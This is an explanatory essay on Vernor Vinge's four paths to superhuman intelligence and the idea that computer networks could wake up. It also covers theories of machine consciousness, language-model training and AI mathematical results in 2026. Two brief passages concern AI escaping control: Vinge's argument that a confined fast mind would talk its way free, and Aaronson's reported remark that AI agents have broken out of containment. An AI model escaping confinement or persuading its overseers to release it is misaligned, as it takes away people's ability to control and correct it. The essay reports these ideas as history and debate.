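# Vernor Vinge's four paths to superhuman intelligence and the idea that computer networks could wake up

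## What did Vinge write in 1993, and how did he change it later?

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer. He taught at San Diego State University and won five Hugo Awards for his fiction. He was the first to widely popularize the idea of the Singularity, his name for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological progress and older models of the future stop working. In 1993 he listed four ways technology might produce such intelligence. One of them, that large computer networks might "wake up", became the popular idea that the internet might do so.

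The list comes from Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium in Westlake, Ohio, on March 30–31, 1993. The sponsors, NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, wanted speculation. According to the printed proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organizers chose keynote speakers who had made major contributions in two different fields. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, fit that description. The magazine *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly changed version, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), in its Winter 1993 issue.

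### The four paths

In Vinge's order, the possibilities were these:

1. Computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. This is artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense. Most of the controversy, he wrote, was about whether a machine could equal a human at all; if it could, he had little doubt that people would build a more intelligent one soon after.
2. Large computer networks "(and their associated users)" that may "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
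3. Interfaces between computers and people so "intimate" that one could reasonably count the users themselves as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biological science that improves the natural human intellect. Vinge named no method.

The parenthesis about users matters because it makes people part of the entity that wakes up, along with the computers. Later in the paper, Vinge described the growing internet as a data processor with "millions of humanly intelligent agents (ourselves)". These components can already think, but it is uncertain whether together they would ever amount to more than a large group of people who can communicate easily.

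Then there are the quotation marks. Vinge put them around both "awake" and "wake up", and he defined neither. The words could mean becoming conscious, in the sense of having experience, or they could mean becoming a single capable agent, and the paper gives some support to each reading. He wrote of the arrival of "self-aware machines", which suggests an inner life. But when he described a future in which the Singularity fails to happen, he wrote that nothing would ever "wake up" and that there would be no intellectual runaway, and there the phrase seems to be about ability. (The interface and biology items have no waking in them, presumably because the humans involved are awake to begin with.)

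### Why he expected it, and when

Vinge thought that having several routes was a reason for confidence, because if one failed, another might succeed. He also wrote that the first three depended in large part on computer hardware, which had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. That steadiness let him put a date on the event. But the shared dependence on hardware weakens the argument from many routes, since those routes could fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four has a 30 percent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent. If all four succeed or fail together with one hardware trend, it is 30 percent. Vinge's routes depend only partly on the same hardware, so their combined chance would fall between these two figures.

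In 1993, Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

The window fits what some specialists then believed about hardware. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on building a machine that thinks. Vinge reported that most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or roughly between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, so computers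 might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If that was true, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and the Singularity might never come.

Vinge did not think hardware alone was sufficient. Software would be "a tricky process" with many false starts, so he expected self-aware machines only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. During a panel at the symposium, the moderator asked how anyone could design something more intelligent than themselves. Vinge replied that "design" might have to take on a weaker meaning. Builders of very large systems would let their tools work on a problem, see what worked well and do more of it, and they would not understand the final creature.

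### Superhumanity and intelligence amplification

A feedback loop drives the Singularity. Intelligence above the human level speeds up progress, which in turn produces still greater intelligence, on a shorter time scale. Vinge credited the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who had described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. His favourite comparison was with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can run "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster than we do would open a similar gap between itself and us.

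In an argument about confining machines, Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, he argued, they would surely find a way to talk themselves free. He called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity", meaning a human-level mind that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He thought most speculation was about the weak form and that the strong form was the better guide to the world after the Singularity.

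Vinge admitted that it was hard to say what strong superhumanity would look like, but his guesses all sound rather like descriptions of networks. Such a mind would probably have many very competent components. It would communicate at bandwidths far above speech or writing, and pieces of its ego could be copied and merged, so that a self might grow or shrink to fit the problem. A waking network therefore resembles what he thought the strongest minds would be like, however they arose.

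Vinge grouped networks and interfaces under intelligence amplification, or IA, which meant using computers and networks to raise human ability rather than building a separate artificial mind. He counted every improvement in people's access to information as a small step in IA, even if the engineers responsible never thought of it that way. He thought it "very likely" that IA was a much easier way to reach superhumanity than pure AI. He argued that the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, and that building on human abilities should be easier than first working out what humans are and then constructing a machine that is all of that.

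Vinge then listed projects for intelligence amplification (IA), including human-computer teams in chess and art, software that would make a working group into a "combination organism", and the internet as a joint tool of people and machines. He had hoped to find that IA was also the safer path, but he was unsure, because amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite" and humans have aggression, evolved over millions of years, that a machine built from scratch might lack.

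### From the symposium to the magazine, and the notes of 2003

The two 1993 texts give the same four paths in slightly different words, but they differ more on the internet. In the symposium paper, Vinge wrote that the internet was progressing faster as a human-machine tool than any other project on his IA list and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He added that computer systems of the day would collapse under their own complexity without the "group mind" of USENET, a worldwide system of discussion groups where administrators traded help. He also wrote, citing a Michael Swanwick novel, that even an internet that "wakes up along with all mankind" could look like a nightmare. In the magazine version, he still described the internet as the fastest-moving item but left out these other remarks, including the suggestion that it might lead to the Singularity first.

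This omission doesn't establish that Vinge changed his mind. The magazine version is shorter throughout and also lacks asides on *Dune* and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, so the cuts may have been ordinary trimming. The internet of 1993 was also a modest basis for predictions. According to workshop notes in NASA's proceedings, symposium participants discussing it with Vinge worried about who would get access. Vinge and another participant replied that public access was growing and gave a local service, the Cleveland Freenet, as an example.

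Vinge annotated the essay in 2003, and the annotated text appears as *Technological Singularity* (2013), a chapter in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*. In the notes, he still found the 2005–2030 window reasonable. He added that the biological path also depends indirectly on computer hardware, which links the four paths more closely than he had allowed in 1993.

Two of the notes are directly about the network path. After the passage on the internet as a compound of humanity and technology, Vinge asked, "But would the result be self-aware?" He also wondered whether intelligence requires self-awareness "only within a limited size range". If so, a large enough compound might be superhumanly intelligent without being self-aware, a distinction that the phrase "wake up" had blurred.

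In the other note, he raised what he now called the strongest objection to the Singularity. People might have all the raw computing power they need and still fail to organize the parts into anything superhuman. His half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" (Moore's law is the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip) was that the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness then adds the same fixed amount to software effectiveness, so exponential improvement in hardware produces only linear improvement in software. The objection applies to every path that relies on computers, but perhaps most to networks, where the parts are already abundant and only the organization is missing.

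### The later lists

Vinge kept rearranging the paths. In April 2005, in his *Talk for USENIX'05*, given at a conference on computer systems, he posed four "What if" questions. He replaced biology with the possibility that "fine-grained distributed systems", small communicating processors embedded everywhere, might be highly successful. His slide read, "The physical world awakes". By September, in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he had restored biology as a form of intelligence amplification.

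Vinge introduced the name Digital Gaia in *Signs of the singularity* (2008), an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduces the essay's five scenarios. In the last, Digital Gaia, the network of embedded microprocessors becomes "sufficiently effective to be considered a superhuman being". Vinge had already remarked in both 1993 texts that, if networking spread far enough into embedded systems, our artifacts as a whole might seem to have suddenly wakened. In the Internet Scenario, humanity does the thinking together with its networks, computers and databases, while Digital Gaia needs only the embedded processors.

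The 2008 wording also doesn't mention waking up. Each of the two networks counts as a superhuman being if it is effective enough, which an observer could in principle check without settling whether it is conscious. *What we talk about when we talk about singularity*, a Rough Type blog post from the time, describes the five as scenarios that could also work in combination.

Vinge's *The Technological Singularity* (2010), notes for a talk at a conference on applied AI, has four headings, and again none is for biology. He gave no explicit reason, though he remarked under intelligence amplification that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context. He now called Digital Gaia a clear-cut, credible path. Unlike in 1993, he pointed out that the human side of networks is limited to a few billion people, however good the connections are, while the machine side has much more room to grow. He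 still hoped that the network path, like intelligence amplification, would let something like humanity guide what came next.

| Path | 1993 | April 2005 | September 2005 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Networks | With their users | "The internet itself" | "The internet itself" | With humanity | With humanity |
| Human-computer interfaces | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
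| Biology | Yes | No | Under IA | Yes | No |
| Digital Gaia | Passing remark | Yes, unnamed | Yes, unnamed | Yes | Yes |

Throughout, he kept his predicted dates and his argument that several routes could lead to superhuman intelligence. In 2010 he called the breadth of projects one of the strongest arguments for the Singularity, then asked what would happen if most or all of them succeeded.

### Common misreports

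In 1993 Vinge wrote that computer networks and their users "may" wake up, as one of four possibilities. He did not forecast that the internet would do so. His 2005 talks came closest to the popular version of the idea, in which the internet itself attains "unquestioned life and intelligence", but he raised this as a question about one possible future among several.

The NASA proceedings and magazine versions of Vinge's essay both list four paths. *Deep Dive* (2023), an online commentary on the essay, has a section called "Three Possibilities of Progress" that quotes the items on computers, networks and interfaces but omits biology.

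Vinge traced the word "singularity" to an earlier source. He quoted the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge added that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. His contribution was that link to superhuman intelligence, which he had been promoting in print since a short piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Some sources credit him with the word as well. The Long Now Foundation's *what if the singularity does not happen* (2007), the page for a lecture he gave, says he invented the metaphor in the 1980s, and Reason's *Rainbows and Artificial Intelligence* calls him "coiner of the term The Singularity".

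ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* includes a summary in which Vinge predicted that computers would be so powerful "by 2030" that a new superintelligence would emerge. That date is close, but 2030 was the latest year in his range, and thirty years from the symposium is 2023. The summary also attributes the superintelligence entirely to powerful computers, which were only one of his four routes.

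## Where did the idea of a network waking up come from, and could it happen?

The idea is older than the internet. In the 1960s the British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke published "Dial F for Frankenstein", a story in which engineers have just joined the world's telephone systems by satellite. (History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* dates it to 1961, Author Wars' *Dial F for Frankenstein* to 1964.) In the journalist John Markoff's summary, the network "spontaneously acts like a newborn baby" and causes chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems. The people who built this mind are not part of it, and the same is true of Skynet in the Terminator films, which began in 1984. Skynet is a network of American defence computers that becomes self-aware on August 29, 1997 and sets out to exterminate humanity.

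Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, has credited Clarke's story as an inspiration, but he sounded doubtful about a thinking web. In a passage that Elon University has collected, he compared neurons, people and web documents, all of which can form random associations. He said neurons work as a team "on a good day", people do so in parts, and web documents "just sit there". He expected the documents to start moving around and interacting before long, but asked whether anyone would bet much money on their making sense as a whole.

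Like Vinge, other writers included people in the networked mind. Gregory Stock's *Metaman*, published in 1993, the year of Vinge's essay, argued that humanity and its machines already form a global superorganism. On that view, there is no future moment of waking. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, reported Daniel Clemmensen's forecast that people and the internet would reach a critical mass together, perhaps around 2006. The combination would then start rewriting itself and be far beyond us within weeks.

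In *Creating Internet Intelligence* (2002), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out steps for engineering computer networks into a worldwide digital mind that people would build and use. The novelist Robert J. Sawyer returned to the idea of a network waking spontaneously in his WWW trilogy, *Wake* (2009), *Watch* and *Wonder*. His Webmind arises from the web alone and becomes the smartest entity on the planet. In the first book, the Chinese government cuts off a large part of the internet, and the half-formed mind feels the separation as a shock.

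By 2012 the idea was familiar enough that Dan Falk asked a neuroscientist, a philosopher, a physicist and Sawyer about it for a Slate article, *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?*

### What Vinge imagined

Vinge's own picture had little in common with Skynet. Vinge (1996), in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, written for a British science fiction convention on the theme of evolution, asked what competition would be like among minds greater than ours. He offered two models. Bacteria swap genes across species boundaries that hardly exist, so the losers' solutions stay in circulation. Corporations compete mainly through knowledge, which often survives the firm that loses, and they grow and shrink all the time. (The bacterial model owes much to the biologist Lynn Margulis, whose view of the biosphere also lay behind what Vinge wrote about the internet in 1993.)

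He then asked readers to imagine a worldwide reasoning system with "thousands of millions of nodes, many of superhuman power". Some nodes would have their own identity, for example because only slow links joined them to the rest, but the links and identities would keep changing. A very large organism might form to work on a hard problem, then break up into "smaller souls", some perhaps only human in size.

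This picture contains no single internet mind. It describes life after the Singularity, when many of the nodes are already superhuman, so it doesn't explain how a network of ordinary computers and people would reach that point. Vinge did write that humans were, for the time being, the dominant and most important part of the system. He later attached the essay to his replies to a group of critics and presented it as one "possible flavor of unknowability".

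Vinge's 2012 talk at Singularity University, listed as "Group Minds" in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, is much closer to everyday life. He now had five paths, with biology back on the list. He considered networks plus humanity the most obviously successful so far, and equated it with social networks. He proposed to classify group minds as a naturalist would animals. They could have anywhere from two members to seven billion, and last from seconds to "forever", which he put at about ten years. They would also differ in who governed them, how fast they gained members and how much harm they did, and some people might belong to one without knowing it.

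Vinge was fairly hopeful about group minds. He said that ten years earlier he would have expected vandals to cripple something like Wikipedia, but they hadn't. He thought real-time computer support could make the public the most powerful intellectual player from 2013 to 2019, which is hard to reconcile with how social media turned out. But he also listed hijacking, infiltration and misinformation among the weaknesses of group minds, and he warned that the government of a large country might lose control of its policies to a nationalistic group mind it had encouraged.

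### Two claims in one phrase

Vinge's classification describes what a group does and doesn't address whether a group such as Wikipedia could be conscious. A network could "wake up" by becoming conscious or by becoming a single capable agent, and because neither implies the other, each needs its own argument. A mouse is probably conscious but not very intelligent, while a corporation can plan and act on a scale that no employee could manage, though few people think it has feelings. In his replies to critics, Vinge applied this distinction to a single mind. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman being might be no deeper than a human's, while an enormous inner society beneath it did most of the thinking. Such a being would be a lot like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

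### Koch's sum

The scientist most responsible for the popular argument is Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who was chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science when he spoke to Slate. His argument concerns consciousness, and it runs roughly like this:

1. The material doesn't matter. Metal and silicon can support a mind as well as living tissue can.
2. A system is conscious if it is complex enough and its parts connect in the right way.
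3. The internet is at least as complex as a human brain.
4. So the internet could be conscious, and perhaps already is.

A rough calculation supports the third premise. The internet links several billion computers, each with hundreds of millions of transistors. Three billion computers with 300 million transistors each would have about 10¹⁸ transistors in total. A human brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, so the internet would have about a thousand times as many transistors as a brain has synapses. In an interview with *The Atlantic* that Gizmodo quoted, Koch used a couple of billion transistors per computer, which gives a total of about 4 × 10¹⁸. He said that no single computer feels anything, but neither does any single nerve cell.

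The arithmetic is correct, but the product would be the same if every cable on Earth were unplugged, so it cannot be evidence that the parts connect in the right way, which the second premise requires. The result also depends on what counts as a part. If each computer on the network corresponds to a nerve cell, the internet of 2012 had a few billion parts, far fewer than the brain's 86 billion.

Koch himself later supplied a good counterexample, the cerebellum.

 

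*Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch, 2015) reports that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells, or about 80 percent. Patients who lose nearly all of it walk unsteadily and slur their speech, but they don't complain of any loss of consciousness, so consciousness doesn't depend simply on the number of parts.

### Objections from design and from evolution

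Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who wrote *Consciousness Explained*, agreed with Koch that the internet could serve as the physical basis for a planetary mind. But he thought its architecture made consciousness "unlikely in the extreme". Evolution organized the connections in brains to serve specific purposes, and even a chimpanzee's brain lacks some features of ours, so he doubted that a network people designed for quite different purposes would happen to share enough of them. The odds are tiny if only brain-like organization can produce a mind. Nobody knows how many other kinds of organization could, if any, so it is hard to judge how strong his argument is.

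The physicist Sean Carroll granted that the internet has the computing capacity of a conscious brain, but asked what would push it toward becoming one. Brains went through millions of generations of natural selection. Sawyer, in the same article, called the internet a one-off, which strengthens Carroll's point because selection needs a population whose members vary and reproduce. Websites and programs compete for users, but that competition doesn't reward the internet as a whole for thinking. Engineers could do the work that selection did for brains, but then people would be building a mind rather than the network waking up on its own.

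Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher and biologist, replied to the article on Science 2.0. He asked why ecosystems aren't conscious if complexity is all it takes. This objection defeats the argument from size alone, but it is weaker against Koch's full view, which also requires the right connections. Pigliucci also asked which principle Koch meant in saying that the internet could "in principle" be conscious. He suspected the phrase only meant that Koch couldn't think of a reason why not.

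Pigliucci thinks the material probably does matter. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's analogy that a computer can simulate every reaction in photosynthesis without producing any sugar. People disagree about whether consciousness is like sugar in this respect. The analogy doesn't refute the claim about ability, because a plan that a computer works out is a real plan.

Broderick thought that the world telephone network, despite its billions of switches, would never "wake up" on reaching some critical density, but that artificial intelligence programs on very fast machines might. He didn't argue the point at length, but it identifies a gap in Clarke's story, which gives no reason for the switches to do anything other than connect calls.

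### What Koch's own theory implies

Koch's views on consciousness rest on integrated information theory, whose chief architect is the psychiatrist and neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. The theory starts from five features that its supporters find in every experience: it exists for itself, it has structure, it is specific, it is unified and it has definite borders. From these they derive requirements for any physical system that has experiences. In simplified form, the calculation goes as follows:

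1. Take a set of connected parts, such as nerve cells or logic gates, and work out how their present state constrains the set's own past and future states.
2. Cut the set wherever a cut makes the least difference. What the cut destroys is the integrated information, written Φ (phi). If it destroys nothing, Φ is zero and the set is no more than its parts.
3. Compare all the sets that overlap. Only the one with the highest Φ is conscious.

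The third step counts against Vinge's version, in which the users are part of the mind. Tononi and Koch consider two people in conversation. The pair forms a system with some integrated information, but far less than either brain has alone, so each person has an experience and the pair does not. In a worked example with five small groups of parts, each group has a Φ of 0.19 and the larger system that contains them has 0.03, so only the five groups count as conscious. The same reasoning applies to the citizens of the United States, and it would apply to a network and its users as long as the links between people stay much weaker than the links inside their heads.

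The theory allows for a sudden awakening. About 200 million fibres join the two halves of a human brain. Tononi and Koch predict that if these fibres were gradually weakened, a single experience would at some point suddenly split into two. By the same reasoning, two minds would merge just as abruptly once the links between them became strong enough. According to the theory, the original two would then no longer have experiences of their own, and the same would apply to internet users whose minds merged in this way.

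The remaining possibility is that the computers could wake up without the people. Tononi and Koch suspect that a digital computer breaks down into many tiny systems with very low Φ, partly because each transistor connects to only a few others. In their view, even a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience "next to nothing". In *Will Machines Ever Become Conscious?*, a December 2019 Scientific American article that he has since revised, Koch repeated that Φ is minute in such machines whatever software they run. He made an exception for hardware designed like a nervous system.

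Nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a realistic system, let alone for the internet. But the internet consists largely of the machines that Koch now says feel almost nothing, and the links between them are much sparser than the wiring inside them. His later position is hard to reconcile with his 2012 suggestion that it might already feel like something to be the internet. *What Counts as Consciousness*, a 2024 interview in Nautilus, lists the conscious internet among his "distinctly speculative" ideas.

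The theory may be wrong. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, Aaronson argued that since nobody can observe consciousness from outside, a theory of it has to get the obvious cases right. He thinks this one fails because it implies that a simple error-correcting circuit, if large enough, would be far more conscious than any human. Aaronson recounts in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi answered this objection with a 14-page rebuttal.

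According to global workspace theory, a rival account that Scientific American also describes, information becomes conscious when it enters a small central workspace and the brain broadcasts it to all the processes that handle language, planning and memory. Software could do the same, so this theory is more open to conscious machines. The internet as a whole doesn't work this way, because it mostly carries separate messages to separate addresses and has no central workspace where one item at a time displaces the others. The two theories differ on whether computers could be conscious, but neither gives much reason to think that today's internet is.

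### Bostrom's missing ingredient

The claim about ability has a better defence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind across many very general fields. Better networks and organizations might produce one without anything waking up. He distinguished it from speed superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes as doing what a human does, but faster. Speed superintelligence is close to Vinge's weak superhumanity. Bostrom added that a society with more collective intelligence is not necessarily better off or wiser.

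Bostrom then turned to the "seemingly more fanciful" idea that the internet might become a "virtual skull" for one unified intellect. One objection is that machine intelligence is hard enough to build on purpose, so there is little reason to expect it to appear by accident. Bostrom answered with a version that doesn't depend on an accident, in which people spend many years improving search, data formats, software agents and the rules by which those agents interact. Eventually the web might have ample computing power and everything else it needs for explosive growth, except for "one crucial ingredient". When somebody adds that, the system could "blaze up with superintelligence".

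Bostrom called this only "at least conceivable", and he didn't name the ingredient. The scenario improves on the argument from size because it explains how a huge network could go on for decades without becoming a mind and then change quickly. It also fits the worry about organization that Vinge raised in 2003. But it makes the network path start to merge with ordinary artificial intelligence, as Bostrom acknowledged. If the ingredient is a clever program, the people who wrote it have built an AI that runs on the network's resources.

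### Four tests

One can ask four questions to tell whether a network has woken up in a sense that distinguishes Vinge's second path from his first.

1. **Did it become a mind without anyone designing it as one?** Clarke's telephone network did. Goertzel's planned digital mind would not count.
2. **Is it spread across the network?** A mind in one building that people consult over the internet fails, since the network only carries its messages. People may be among the parts, as they are for Vinge.
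3. **Does it act as one agent?** Wikipedia passes the first two tests but has no goals apart from those of its editors. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, in which volunteers' computers look for very large prime numbers, has a single goal, but people chose it and the system can't adopt another.
4. **Is it superhuman?** It has to surpass any human across a wide range of intellectual work. The prime search found a number with more than two million digits in 1999, which no person could have done by hand, and it can do nothing else.

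Consciousness is not on the list because there is no agreed way to check for it, and a network could pass all four tests without being conscious. Sawyer's fictional Webmind passes all four. Bostrom's web would pass the last three. Whether it passed the first would depend on what the missing ingredient was and whether the people who added it were trying to make a mind.

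## How did machine intelligence arrive, and what part did networks play?

The most capable machines of 2026 came by Vinge's first path. Companies set out to build artificial intelligence and trained it in their own data centres, so it did not depend on a network waking up by accident. The internet still supplied much of what the companies needed, and many of the resulting systems now work together in networks.

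### How developers make a model

The leading systems are large language models. Each is a neural network, which is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Making one takes roughly five steps:

1. Developers gather a huge body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The parameters start out random.
2. The network takes in a passage and gives a probability to every token that might come next. A training program compares this with the token that really does come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. If it gives "Paris" a 20 percent chance after "The capital of France is", the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. At 90 percent it would be about 0.1.
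3. The program works out how each parameter affected the penalty and moves all of them slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. To predict well, the network has to pick up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning.
4. People compare the network's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.
5. The network attempts tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

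Developers can then turn the model into an AI agent by connecting it to software tools and letting it work through a task over many steps.

Training runs on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly exchange results. Ordinary internet connections are too slow for the usual training methods, so companies put the chips in purpose-built data centres and connect them with very fast links.

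### How this compares with what Vinge expected

Vinge expected the hardware to come first, and it did. Researchers built simple neural networks in the 1950s and had a practical way to train deeper ones by the 1980s, but they waited decades for computers fast enough to make them impressive. Whether today's data centres have more raw power than a brain depends on how much a single neuron computes, a question that divided the 1992 workshop. Vinge also expected the software to take a lot of experimentation, and developers still find out what works largely by trying it.

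In 1993 Vinge imagined that the breakthrough might surprise even the researchers, who would protest, "We were just tweaking some parameters". He probably had in mind people adjusting a few settings by hand. Training is almost literally the tweaking of parameters, but a program adjusts billions at a time. Training has also produced surprises. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) report in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that when developers reward models only for correct answers, the models begin to debate in their written reasoning, with objections and checks, although nobody trained them to.

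Machine intelligence arrived gradually, not at a single moment. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, traces the first signs to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program of a decade earlier. He writes that the signs grew stronger with language models and agents, and came faster in the summer of 2026.

In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge made a sharper prediction, based on how people built large systems. If they kept treating the work as "software engineering", with deterministic methods, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint, in which software lags far behind hardware and progress stagnates. If they turned to "non-deterministic, biological approaches", he thought the Singularity was probably on its way, and that animal or biological terms might best describe the most powerful systems within ten or fifteen years.

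This was a good guess. Nobody writes down the rules that a language model follows. It starts from random numbers, training shapes it, and it usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The timing was decent too, since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the present boom, dates from 2012. The chips, training programs and data centres still depend on ordinary engineering. Vinge also thought people would accept "animal unpredictability" in life-critical systems that were large and complex enough. He pointed out that people had trusted animals with their lives before, and gave Lassie as his example.

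### What the internet contributed

The internet's largest contribution was text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives the data mix for GPT-3, an OpenAI model and an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. About 60 percent of GPT-3's training text came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Another 22 percent came from pages linked in upvoted posts on the forum Reddit. Two collections of books supplied 8 percent each, and English Wikipedia supplied 3 percent. (Rounding brings the total to 101.) Common Crawl, the pages linked on Reddit and Wikipedia all came from the web, and together they made up about 85 percent.

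OpenAI weighted these sources out of proportion to their size. Wikipedia made up only 3 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens available, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 on it more than three times over, while using less than half of the Common Crawl text. Reddit's voters unknowingly helped choose the training text.

Many developers have since stopped publishing such details, but Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives some. Qwen3 trained on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, 120 times as many tokens as GPT-3's 300 billion. Some of that text came from earlier Qwen models, which extracted it from documents or wrote new textbook passages, questions and code. Humans no longer write all the training text, but the earlier models learned to write from human writing. Evans and colleagues call every parameter "a compressed residue of communicative exchange".

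The internet also gives users access to finished models, lets their ratings and conversations help train the next ones, and lets AI agents act online.

None of this makes the internet itself a mind. People wrote most of the text before anyone thought of training a model on it, and they are not part of the finished model, whereas the "associated users" in Vinge's network path would have been part of the superhuman intelligence. Developers copied the web's contents into a separate machine, which is close to the reverse of Bostrom's idea of adding a missing ingredient to the web.

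The role of this text also exposes a weakness in one of Vinge's arguments. He thought intelligence amplification would be much easier than pure AI because AI developers would first have to work out what humans are. Developers skipped that step because a neural network can learn much about how people think from what they have written.

### What the machines could do by late 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by its AI. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods give is NP-hard. Computer scientists therefore expect that no fast method for doing so exists.

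The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that people had understood almost none of the new proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years toward proving the conjecture. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and described the central construction as "alien craziness". According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), rumours of the proof had already prompted three computer scientists to rush to publish a milestone result of their own.

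In 1998 Vinge listed another symptom of an approaching Singularity, which was that the most effective research organizations would no longer have a crippling shortage of scientists. A release of 372 results in one day looks a lot like that symptom, at least in mathematics.

On November 23, in the same month that Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this as an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. The proofs show that any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Much smaller circuits are enough to compute the determinant, which looks very similar.

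On December 2, Anthropic released a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. An internal Claude model found an operator that doesn't. Go Check Yourself reports in *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) that it rebuilt the formal proof and that three independent checkers accepted it.

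The same generation of models can still fail at tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 of these tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Part of the drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

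The economist John Quiggin doubts that any of this amounts to a Singularity. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) compared superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be 20 years away. Six weeks later, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) set out two scenarios. In the first, superintelligent agents arrive and AI grows until it takes over the economy. In the second, AI transforms coding, mathematics and some other fields but has little effect on the rest, and investors lose most of the money they put into data centres. He found the second "a bit more plausible" but added that nobody could be sure.

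His argument depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, or how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose the price falls to a tenth of its original level. If the elasticity is 1, people buy ten times as much and total spending stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, spending roughly triples, and with 0.5 it falls to about a third. Quiggin thinks the elasticity has been close to 1 for decades, which is why information technology has kept a fairly constant share of the economy while computers became vastly cheaper.

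His second scenario already allows for a revolution in mathematics, so the autumn's proofs don't refute it. They do make "20 years away" hard to defend, unless superhuman AI has to beat people at nearly everything. If it does, the inconsistent answers in *Humanity's First Exam* give him some support. But his economic argument is about revenue, and a company could build a superhuman mathematician and still lose money on it.

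Aaronson has little patience with this kind of doubt. He recalls that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematical problems. Now that both have happened, he objects to people who simply name another feat as the new threshold for panic.

### Are they awake?

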